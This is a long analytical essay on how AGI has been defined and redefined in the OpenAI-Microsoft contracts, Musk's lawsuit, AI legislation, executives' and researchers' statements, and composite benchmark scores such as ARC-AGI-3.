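Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information about an undisclosed agreement from that year. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The evidence for it is leaked documents that OpenAI had given to investors, while the 2019 definition comes from a court exhibit and the companies announced the later terms.

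*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes the test as a requirement for ChatGPT to generate $100 billion before anyone could declare AGI. But the reported wording concerns the *ability* to generate profits, so even this numerical test was open to dispute, and OpenAI might have met it with a convincing forecast without having earned the profits. The words "only when" also make the profits a minimum condition, and the charter's wording may have applied as well.

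The $100 billion figure makes more sense as protection for investors than as a measure of intelligence. OpenAI capped its investors' returns at the time, and under the test, AGI could not end Microsoft's rights until OpenAI could at least pay those returns in full. A company could earn that much from a popular but narrow product, or earn little from a highly intelligent system if its competitors had one too.

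The threshold could also have risen. When Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026, Musk's lawyer took him through a January 2023 memo that projected a $92 billion return on Microsoft's $13 billion. GeekWire reports that a footnote showed a 20 percent annual increase starting in 2025. Four such increases would turn $92 billion into about $191 billion. If the profits required by the AGI test grew at the same rate, a machine would have needed about twice the earning power to qualify, even if no one's view of what intelligence is had changed.

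OpenAI once had doubts about using money in this way. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) quotes a 2018 term sheet in which OpenAI warned investors that it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so too early. This is consistent with the $100 billion test if the board made the decision but had to apply the profit condition. A declaration could have freed OpenAI from much of what it owed Microsoft, so Microsoft had good reason to want a demanding test.

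### An expert panel, then fixed dates

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still make any declaration of AGI, but that an independent expert panel would have to verify it. OpenAI and Microsoft also reduced what depended on the verdict, and the terms that OpenAI (2026) published the following April reduced it further.

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI declares it and the panel verifies it | Nobody needs to |
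| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Developers' access to OpenAI's models | Only through Azure until AGI | Through any cloud |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

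Under the October terms, OpenAI still had a large financial reason to want AGI verified early. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at about 20 percent of revenue. On a hypothetical $50 billion in annual revenue, each year of delay would cost OpenAI $10 billion. Once AGI was verified, Microsoft would lose that income, its exclusive position and its access to research methods.

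The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration of AGI, but it did not make the definition clearer. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that the companies did not disclose the panel's members, its criteria or the definition of AGI it would use. Judges have earlier cases to guide them when they apply vague words such as "reasonable", but this panel would have had none.

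Elsewhere in the same agreement, the companies relied on a measurable quantity, computing power. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI independently, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI had declared AGI, its models would be subject to computing limits. The limits were well above what the leading systems of the time needed.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. In a joint statement with Microsoft the same day, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, "remains the same", but the statement did not include the definition.

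The assurance lasted two months. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that the talks began because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would break their contract. The companies therefore dropped the AGI clause while negotiating over cloud services, and there is no sign that they were arguing about whether a particular model qualified as AGI.

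The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. It says OpenAI will make its payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", from which Willison infers that the clause no longer applies. The Decoder reads the terms the same way. OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early by reaching AGI, but it can now use any cloud, and its payments are capped. GeekWire cites a report that the cap is $38 billion. At a 20 percent share, OpenAI would reach it after $190 billion of revenue. Microsoft gave up exclusivity. In return, it no longer has to worry that a declaration of AGI will stop the payments, or pay OpenAI a share of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models.

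### Did interests set the definition?

The history fits the narrative view quite well. None of these changes came from a discovery about intelligence, and the $100 billion figure came from investors' entitlements. Fletcher and Khan argue that a contractual threshold can reward postponement or "definitional drift" even when the technology hasn't changed. The companies also relied on the term while their leaders disparaged it. The Decoder notes that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before he agreed to have a panel verify it.

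Reuters offers a more mundane explanation, that contracts involving a lot of money need a trigger both sides can check. It mainly compares them to catastrophe bonds, whose buyers cover an insurer's losses if a disaster happens. Early versions had unclear terms, and after a 2008 hurricane a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what the bond covered. Issuers have since moved toward triggers such as the wind speed at a specified place. Similarly, companies that buy experimental drugs tie later payments to events such as approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

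These explanations are compatible, since conflicting interests are why two companies need a checkable trigger. But the two explain different parts of the history. Interests better explain the $100 billion test, because an investor's maximum return has no obvious connection to general intelligence. The need for a checkable trigger better explains the limits on computing power and the final choice of 2030 and 2032, but not the panel, whose verdict would have been harder to predict than a profit figure.

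The evidence that the companies changed the *meaning* of AGI is also weaker than the number of revisions suggests. In the published terms, they changed who would decide whether AGI had been reached and what would follow. Only the leaked test gives AGI a new meaning, and the February statement does not make clear whether that test still applied.

A checkable trigger can fail to match the event it stands for. A storm can ruin a city while the wind gauge stays just below the agreed speed, and the bondholders then pay nothing. OpenAI and Microsoft accepted a similar mismatch, since OpenAI's payments will end by 2030 whether AGI arrives years earlier or hasn't arrived by then. Their choice of a date doesn't show that AGI is unmeasurable, because a property can be real and still take too long or cost too much to establish for a contract to rely on it.

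OpenAI's contracts may still depend on AGI in some cases. Reuters cites a report that part of Amazon's investment could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making deals that stop at AGI, because he considered it a "near-term thing". Under the reported Amazon condition, achieving AGI would instead help release money.

### AGI in Musk's lawsuit

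Elon Musk, who cofounded OpenAI and owns its competitor xAI, sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed the charitable mission he had paid to support. OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which The Verge quotes, give its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". A court could judge much of his complaint without deciding what AGI is, because Musk mainly objected to who owned OpenAI and who profited from it.

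His other argument did depend on the definition. Fletcher and Khan cite his claim in the complaint that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had already achieved a form of AGI. If so, Microsoft had no right to them under its license, which covered only technology short of AGI.

The claim that GPT-4 was AGI looks weak on a plain reading of the 2019 contract. GPT-4 could write passable essays and code when asked, but it was not highly autonomous and could not outperform people at most paid work. It would qualify under a looser definition, such as Agüera y Arcas's view that AGI arrived with the first large language models.

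To defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI needed a strict definition of AGI that excluded GPT-4. This reversed its interest in its dealings with Microsoft, where it stood to gain from a loose definition that would let it declare AGI early. Yet in an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans", without saying that it had to be autonomous or outperform them at most work. The phrase appears in a summary of OpenAI's mission, where its lawyers were not proposing a test, though taken literally it would have helped Musk.

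Musk's own statements were no more precise. In March 2026 he posted that Tesla would be "one of the companies to make AGI", and the post became a trial exhibit. It is consistent with his claim about GPT-4, since more than one company can make AGI, but he didn't specify what Tesla would have to build.

The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reassured the jurors that "this isn't a technical case". The Information reported before the closing arguments that AGI had been ever-present in the trial but had "eluded direct discussion". The judge had stopped both sides from discussing AGI's risks in detail, because the case was about whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

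On May 18, the jury found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing, so it did not answer even that question (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The nine jurors took less than two hours and never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, who agreed with the jurors and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, PBS reported.

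Fletcher and Khan wrote that the filings had made definitions of AGI "the basis for court rulings". But the ruling depended on when Musk had sued, and the verdict did not settle whether GPT-4 was AGI.

### Definitions that an official could apply

Legislators who want to regulate very capable AI also have to decide what makes a law apply. In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that defines artificial superintelligence. Roughly, such a system must be able to work autonomously for long periods toward broad goals, match or exceed people across most domains or tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control.

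An official would struggle to apply the bill's definition, because somebody would have to list the domains, choose the people for comparison and decide how likely an escape from control must be. The bill also uses "superintelligence" for a system that only matches people at most things, which is close to what METR and others call AGI. So a company whose system met the bill's definition could still deny having built superintelligence in the usual sense.

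However, a developer's main duties under the bill depend on the amount of computing used in training, not on that definition. Developers would have to submit any system trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations for government testing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law the same month, uses the same threshold to define a "frontier model" and does not use the term AGI.

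An official can check such a number from a company's records. Suppose a developer uses 20,000 chips, each of which carries out $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. After 100 days the total is about $0.7 \times 10^{26}$, which is below the limit. After 150 days it is just over $1.0 \times 10^{26}$, and the law applies. Two inspectors with the same records should get the same answer, but no one could promise that consistency from the expert panel.

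Officials turned a vague idea of generality into a rough numerical test under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act covers "general-purpose" models, which must show "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Those words are hard to apply consistently without guidance, so in 2025 the European Commission published a rule of thumb. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Many models that fall far short of common ideas of AGI meet that standard.

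A law that only requires research can leave the meaning of AGI vague. The US defense policy act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of advanced AI, including AGI. The committee can study several possible meanings because choosing one doesn't give any company a right or take one away.

Computing power is a convenient trigger, but it measures how much computation went into a system and only loosely indicates what the system can do. A developer who finds a more efficient training method can build a more capable model and still stay under the limit. Lawmakers therefore have to keep revising the number, and California's act requires a state agency to review its definitions every year from 2027.

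## How companies, investors and researchers have changed what AGI means

An executive can change what people mean by AGI just by using the word differently in an interview. Hanna and Bender claim that people in the industry do this to suit themselves. The weeks around OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 are a good test of this claim, because three executives who stood to profit from the same model all discussed AGI publicly.

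### Three executives and one model

Asked about AGI on an August 26 earnings call, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that “for many tasks, we could say that we’ve already achieved AGI”, but called such milestones “kind of senseless at this point” (Duprey, *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”*, 2026). He said it mattered more that AI was doing useful work at a profit and that more computing power would bring more profit. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), adds that he saw little to argue about because the industry had not even agreed on what intelligence was.

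Sam Altman was dismissive too. On the podcast *Sources* he called AGI “a very poorly defined” term and an “irrelevant marketing term”, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In a fuller and slightly milder version, translated by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026), Altman said he had been *going* to call it a marketing term. He also suggested that AGI was “sort of” here. The episode, which was out by September 3, is probably the long interview that 新智元 dates to August 26, in which Altman expected AGI by the end of 2026.

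Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, presented Astra to reporters on September 3 and ended with “Welcome to the AGI era”. He also said it was “not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era”, and that people looking back in a few years might date AGI to this model.

Reporters disagreed about whether the company was making this claim. Franzen (2026) wrote in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI thought Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, and put the charter definition next to the claim. But Horne (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI and that Brockman was giving his personal opinion. Fried (2026) wrote in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman left users to decide whether the model qualified. An exchange quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) supports Horne's account.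 Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a “mission concept or spiritual concept”.

Huang's post followed on Sunday, September 6. He began with the roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips that OpenAI had used to train Astra, then wrote “AGI has arrived” and congratulated OpenAI, and ended with “400K GPUs coming online next”. Eleven days earlier he had called the milestone senseless. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that the post was his second such announcement of the year. In March he had based the claim on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, and said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia.

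None of the three checked Astra against a definition. Brockman came closest when he stressed how well it operates a computer, which matters for doing paid work, and posted that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated". ARC Prize, which had tested the model, said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. He listed ten criteria of his own and judged that Astra met one or two.

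OpenAI's own definitions would not have been simple to apply. The charter doesn't define economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that OpenAI's other phrase, "generally smarter than humans", doesn't specify which humans or whether the machine may use tools.

### Where the laboratories set the bar

Fletcher and Khan call the companies' definitions “political instruments” because each draws attention to what its author wants people to measure. They quote Google DeepMind's 2025 definition of AGI as AI that is “at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks”. That year Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that people often see AGI as the point where an AI can “match human performance at all tasks”. A system that equaled people at only 90 percent of cognitive tasks would meet the first definition but not the second.

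Microsoft had a financial reason to prefer a strict test, since it would lose rights and income once OpenAI reached AGI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed an even stricter test in February 2025. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies announcing their own AGI milestones were engaged in “nonsensical benchmark hacking”, and that the real benchmark would be the world economy growing at 10 percent, about three times the usual rate. Such growth depends on how quickly businesses and governments adopt AI, so a machine could outperform people at everything for years without meeting Nadella's target.

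Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also asks more of AGI than his competitors do. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, writes that Hassabis requires AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities and to have them consistently, so a system that reasons like a Nobel laureate in one setting and is helpless in another doesn't qualify. Hassabis has proposed a thought experiment in which researchers train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Almost no human physicist could have passed this test, so it requires much more than matching a typical adult.

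People at Anthropic have used different standards. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei wrote about "powerful AI" instead of AGI because he considered the older term imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction. He described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that could work alone on a task for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has suggested that some existing models may already have reached a kind of AGI. Fletcher and Khan report that she cited Claude's coding, which she compared with that of the company's best engineers.

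Their fellow cofounder Ben Mann prefers the term “transformative AI”, which he would measure with an “Economic Turing Test”. An AI passes for a particular job if an employer tries it out and hires it without knowing that it is a machine. By his measure, AI is transformative once it can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. Suppose a town's only workers are 1,000 clerks who earn $40,000 a year each and 100 lawyers who earn $400,000 each. Both groups earn $40 million in total, so an AI that could get hired for just one of the two jobs would reach the threshold, whichever job it was.

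Mann's test is more exact than OpenAI's charter because it includes a number and specifies how employers should judge. It is also easier to meet in one respect, because the AI only has to be good enough to hire, while the charter requires it to outperform people.

### Investors between two moods

In January 2026, two partners at Sequoia Capital, a venture firm that has invested in OpenAI, published an essay called *2026: This is AGI*. Their "functional" definition of AGI was the ability to figure things out. A person who can do that has some knowledge, can reason about it, and can keep trying until something works. They argued that AI had gained knowledge from training and the ability to reason from extra computing time on hard questions, and was gaining the ability to keep trying from agents that work on a task for a long time. They admitted that such a loose definition would not settle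 any philosophical argument.

This definition doesn't specify what the system must figure out or how often it must succeed, so it could apply to a junior programmer, a crow with a bent wire or Astra. It may still help an investor judge whether a startup can sell an agent as a worker, which is a different question from whether machines have matched human intelligence. But Sequoia also owned shares in companies that would be worth more if customers believed AGI had arrived.

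Investors have sometimes played down AGI. Fortune (2025) described a change of mood that summer. In April, Eric Schmidt, by then an investor, predicted AGI within three to five years. By August, he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI, arguing that it distracted people from building useful technology. David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI, called AGI "overhyped". Schmidt's investments had presumably not changed much in four months, so his financial interest alone can't explain his change of message.

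### New names for the goal

Several companies have renamed the goal without giving it up. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told The Verge that Meta was working toward general intelligence, though he had no “one-sentence, pithy definition” of it. He said he wanted people to know about the goal because the best researchers like to work on ambitious problems. Sociologists of expectations attribute this recruiting effect to such promises, but executives rarely describe it openly. In mid-2025, while offering researchers enormous pay packages, he set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and promised “personal superintelligence” for everyone, again without giving a test for it.

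Suleyman announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft that November, days after a new agreement with OpenAI had freed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself. He called the goal “humanist superintelligence”, meaning very advanced AI that stays under human control and serves people. The word “humanist” adds a condition about whom the system should serve, which no test of ability can check.

Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank was helping to pay for the Stargate data centers, said at the project's launch in January 2025 that AGI was coming “very, very soon”. He said it was not the goal, because artificial superintelligence would follow. If Son is right, investors who have paid for AGI will still have superintelligence to fund when AGI arrives.

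Altman has moved in the same direction. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman: OpenAI’s New Model Passes AGI Threshold* (2025) reports that he called AGI “a very sloppy term” in January 2025 and preferred OpenAI's scale of five levels, which runs from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organization. He said that for each level, you could find people who would call it AGI. Despite the article's title, he was explaining why he didn't want to talk about a threshold.

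Later, on the *Big Technology Podcast*, he suggested that AGI might already have gone by unnoticed. Windows Central quotes him as explaining that “we never defined that”. OpenAI had in fact defined AGI in its charter, but it never said how to tell whether a system met the definition.

### Researchers have stakes too

Outside the companies' executive offices, people disagree just as widely about AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that AGI had arrived with language models. Agüera y Arcas argued to Musser that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate. He called language an “AGI-complete” task, meaning a system that masters it gains access to everything else, because predicting the next word of any text requires knowing about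 its subject.

The human brain seems to be a counterexample, because some people who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do math, play chess or write music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language and reasoning so cleanly. He may well be right, but his argument mainly shows how many things people can *ask* a model to do. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, also accepted any sentence a user typed. To exclude ELIZA, he has to require some success at the tasks, which means setting a level of ability after all, as *Levels of AGI* does.

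Ben Goertzel does not think that Astra qualifies as AGI. He told Musser that he had been using it and that it only did things he could do himself, but faster. He also thought it lacked a creative spark. The first objection would be an odd test for AGI as Mark Gubrud used the term in his 1997 paper, since a machine only had to take a person's place. If solving new problems takes creativity, the second objection is closer to Goertzel's own early definition, which required a system to solve problems it had not encountered before.

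Joscha Bach wants a system that learns more from less reading, and he objects to the vast computing power that current models use on even the simplest question. He expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than people and to reason “much better than us”. Taken literally, this standard excludes every human being, which supports Agüera y Arcas's complaint that people now use “AGI” to mean something superhuman.

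These researchers have a stake in what counts as AGI. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president of a company that sells language models. Goertzel leads SingularityNET, which is trying to build AGI by other methods, and Bach's institute studies machine consciousness. If language models are already AGI, there is less reason to support either effort. Marcus has argued for years that language models are a poor route to AGI, so his reputation is at stake. But a researcher's beliefs can lead to both his stake and his argument. Goertzel may promote another approach because he thinks language models lack something, in which case his interest tells us little about whether he is right.

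### The AI effect

People were raising the standard for machine intelligence long before any company sold AGI. In the *AI effect*, people treat a task as a sign of intelligence until a machine can do it, and then decide that it was only computation. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the idea that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Hofstadter has argued that people redefine “real intelligence” to keep humans separate from machines, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

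That article, from November 2025, gives two recent examples. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam without convincing many people that it was intelligent. In 2025, GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The test had been the best-known benchmark for machine intelligence since 1950, but the result got little news coverage.

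Some of this may be wounded pride, but people also learn from seeing machines succeed. In his 1979 book, for example, Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. When Deep Blue won its first game against Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1996, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. He did lower his opinion of chess after a machine mastered it, but Deep Blue had also refuted his prediction, because it could do nothing except play chess.

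Chollet's point about chess, that a good test of people can be a poor test of machines, applies to exams too. Suppose 90 of every 100 people who pass the bar exam can manage a client's case over several months, because studying for it also teaches them much of the job, but only 10 of every 100 AI systems that pass can do so. Nobody could have known this before machines passed the exam. A law firm that then stops relying on the score does so because it has learned that the score doesn't predict what the firm cares about, not to protect human dignity.

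A critic who drops a test for this reason should be able to name something the machine lacks that the test was supposed to guarantee. Mike Knoop, a cofounder of ARC Prize, did so after Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3. According to Bauschard, Knoop accepted that Astra could make sense of unfamiliar environments and pursue goals in them, and identified invention as the main remaining gap. ARC-AGI-4 will focus on invention. ARC Prize does need a reason to produce another benchmark, but Knoop told developers what it would test before they had a system that could pass.

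Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales set a vaguer challenge. He told Information Age he was confident that people would find “trivial things that an eight-year-old can do” at which Astra fails. He may be right, but unless somebody lists those things in advance, critics can always look for another one, and nobody could ever be sure that a machine had passed.

Learning more about machines can also lead people to lower their standard for AGI. Before language models, few people expected a machine that could discuss almost any subject but was unreliable at arithmetic. Agüera y Arcas concluded from such a machine that generality doesn't require a high level of ability. Whether or not he is right to call it AGI, he was responding to a new discovery about machines.

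### Who raised the bar and who lowered it

The table compares each statement with the ordinary idea of AGI as matching people at most cognitive tasks. The second entry for Elon Musk comes from an essay on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026), which describes his forecast of September 1 as a standard based on the labor market.

| Actor | Date | Definition or verdict | What the actor stood to gain | Bar |
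|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | 2023 | Language models already had the essentials of AGI | Credit for a technology that Google sells | Lower |
| Musk | 2024 | GPT-4 was a form of AGI | A stronger case against OpenAI and Microsoft | Lower |
| Amodei | October 2024 | “Powerful AI” beats Nobel laureates in most fields | Investors who expect a bigger prize | Higher |
| Nadella | February 2025 | The world economy grows at 10 percent | Longer access to OpenAI's technology | Higher |
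| Sequoia Capital | January 2026 | The ability to figure things out | More valuable AI companies | Lower |
| Musk | September 2026 | AI does all digital work unaided, by the end of 2027 | Time for his own AI company to catch up | Higher |
| Brockman | September 2026 | “The AGI era” has begun | Sales of Astra | Lower |
| Huang | September 2026 | AGI has arrived | Sales of Nvidia chips | Lower |
| Hassabis | By September 2026 | The full human range, without weak spots | Less credit for a rival | Higher |
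| Goertzel | September 2026 | Astra is not AGI | Support for his own approach | Higher |

The plausible motives in each row are weaker evidence for the narrative view than they seem, because most of these people have several interests, and anyone who already knows what they said can pick the interest that fits. If Hassabis had announced that AGI was here, his row would mention Google's sales of Gemini. A few people's interests were clear beforehand. Microsoft's contract gave Nadella a reason to want AGI to come late, while Musk had a reason to want it early because of a lawsuit that depended on GPT-4 being AGI.

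A fairer test is to compare what one person said before and after his interests changed. Musk is the closest example. In 2024 his lawyers needed a definition of AGI loose enough to include GPT-4, and they used one. By September 2026 a jury and judge had rejected his case, and he was predicting that AI would do all digital work unaided by the end of 2027, which was far beyond GPT-4's abilities. This is the strongest evidence in the record that a person's interests determined how he defined AGI. It would be stronger if Musk had clearly offered the forecast as a definition. The Huxiu essay lists him among three people who had just announced AGI, but his forecast was for a date more than a year away.

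OpenAI's history suggests the opposite. Under the agreement of October 2025, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended its payments to Microsoft, so OpenAI stood to gain billions of dollars by making one, but it didn't. In April 2026 it gave up that possible gain, and a little over four months later its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the AGI era. A simple theory of financial interest would predict the reverse order. One possible explanation is that the claim had become easier to make. No panel would examine it and no partner would lose money by it, so Brockman could use it to promote a product. This seems roughly right, but it means that interest affected how freely he used the word more than how he defined it.

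People with nearly the same interest also disagreed. Brockman and Hassabis both sell general-purpose models, but Brockman announced an AGI era while Hassabis said AGI should be able to come up with general relativity. Altman and Brockman differed even though they run the same company. Altman's comment about marketing did little to help OpenAI, since he made it shortly before a launch at which Brockman used the term to great effect, although nobody can hold a company to an irrelevant term. 新智元 thinks Altman needed to deliver AGI before OpenAI's planned stock market listing in 2027. That fits his prediction of AGI by the end of 2026, but it doesn't explain why he would belittle the term in the same period.

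ARC Prize's verdict is more credible than most because the organization passed up the worldwide publicity it could have had by announcing that its benchmark had detected the first AGI. But a negative verdict also keeps its next benchmark relevant.

Self-interest is therefore a fairly good guide to who will say that AGI has arrived, and when. The loudest announcements came from people with something to sell, and the September ones came within days of a product launch. Self-interest is a much poorer guide to how strict a definition someone will choose or what it will contain. Hassabis, Goertzel and Knoop each had some reason to deny that Astra was AGI, but those reasons did not require them to raise the same objection. All three chose invention as the missing ability, whether they described it as a new theory of physics, a creative spark or new concepts. They may have influenced each other,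 but the simplest explanation is that systems had become good at most of the older tests and invention was the weakness that remained visible.

Hassabis's thought experiment also makes it possible to check his sincerity later. If somebody trains a system only on text written up to 1910 and it produces general relativity, Hassabis will have to either accept the result or explain what the test failed to measure.

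## Whether rival measures agree about the same system

If the technical view is right and AGI is one underlying property, separately designed tests should rank AI systems in roughly the same order, just as Regnault's air thermometers agreed with each other. Systems should also approach the thresholds of different definitions at about the same time. Researchers can check both predictions without guessing at anyone's motives. The first could hold without the second, since two exams can rank a class of students identically even if everyone passes one and fails the other.

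### The profile behind a total

In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues graded GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent across ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points. Both models' scores varied widely from one ability to another.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
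| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The total score doubled, but three of the ten abilities did not improve. Mathematics reached full marks while memory storage stayed at zero, which would be odd if all ten abilities reflected one property.

Some of these scores are probably out of date. GPT-5 got no points for working out an unstated rule from feedback, but GPT-6 Astra does something close to this in ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5 also got no points for avoiding made-up facts. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that Astra's hallucination rate on its knowledge test was 51 percent, down from 92 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

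The weakness in memory storage may have lasted longer. The research group Epoch AI had models play a complex board game repeatedly, and in July *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported “little evidence of AI learning from experience”.

### How the averaging rule changes the score

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten results, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this overstates how general a system is, because abilities depend on each other, as reasoning does on working memory.

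One alternative is the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. A single zero makes the product zero, so a system that scores 100 in nine abilities and 0 in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90 but a geometric mean of 0.

Fourati's measure covers a range of rules that includes both. For $n$ scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the generalized mean is

$$M_p = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}$$

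When $p = 1$, this is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ falls, the weakest scores matter more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0 and gives the harmonic mean at $p = -1$. Fourati averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1.

The choice of rule can reverse a ranking, as two invented systems show:

| System | Arithmetic mean | Fourati's measure | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
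| Nine scores of 100 and one of 0 | 90 | about 36 | 0 |
| Ten scores of 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

On Hendrycks's data, Fourati's measure lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 to 24. (Fourati's starting total for GPT-5 is a point higher than the published one.) GPT-5 still ranks above GPT-4, but it looks much further from AGI than it did with the original score.

The stricter rules are also partly arbitrary. GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0 because it scored zero on memory storage, but Fourati reports 16. The calculation replaces each zero with a tiny positive number so that the formula still works when $p$ is negative. A minimum of 1 percent would have given about 39.

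The rules also give different measures of progress, even when applied to the same ten scores. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 for memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points, while its geometric mean, by Fourati's method, would rise from 16 to about 55.

Fourati supports the stricter measure by noting that its score for GPT-5, 24, is much closer than 58 to the 10 to 18 percent that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the designers made them. It is better to choose a rule based on what the score is for. Someone who wants a system to run a project alone for months should care about its worst ability, while someone who will supervise it closely may care more about the average. The choice of rule, like the choice of weights,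 doesn't affect whether a system is AGI on Hendrycks's definition.

### ARC-AGI-3 with and without retained reasoning

Even on a single benchmark, one model can get very different scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results in two *harnesses*. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, what it keeps from one step to the next and which tools it can use.

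ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
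|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. Astra did better with the adapter at the lowest effort setting than without it at the highest. The best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

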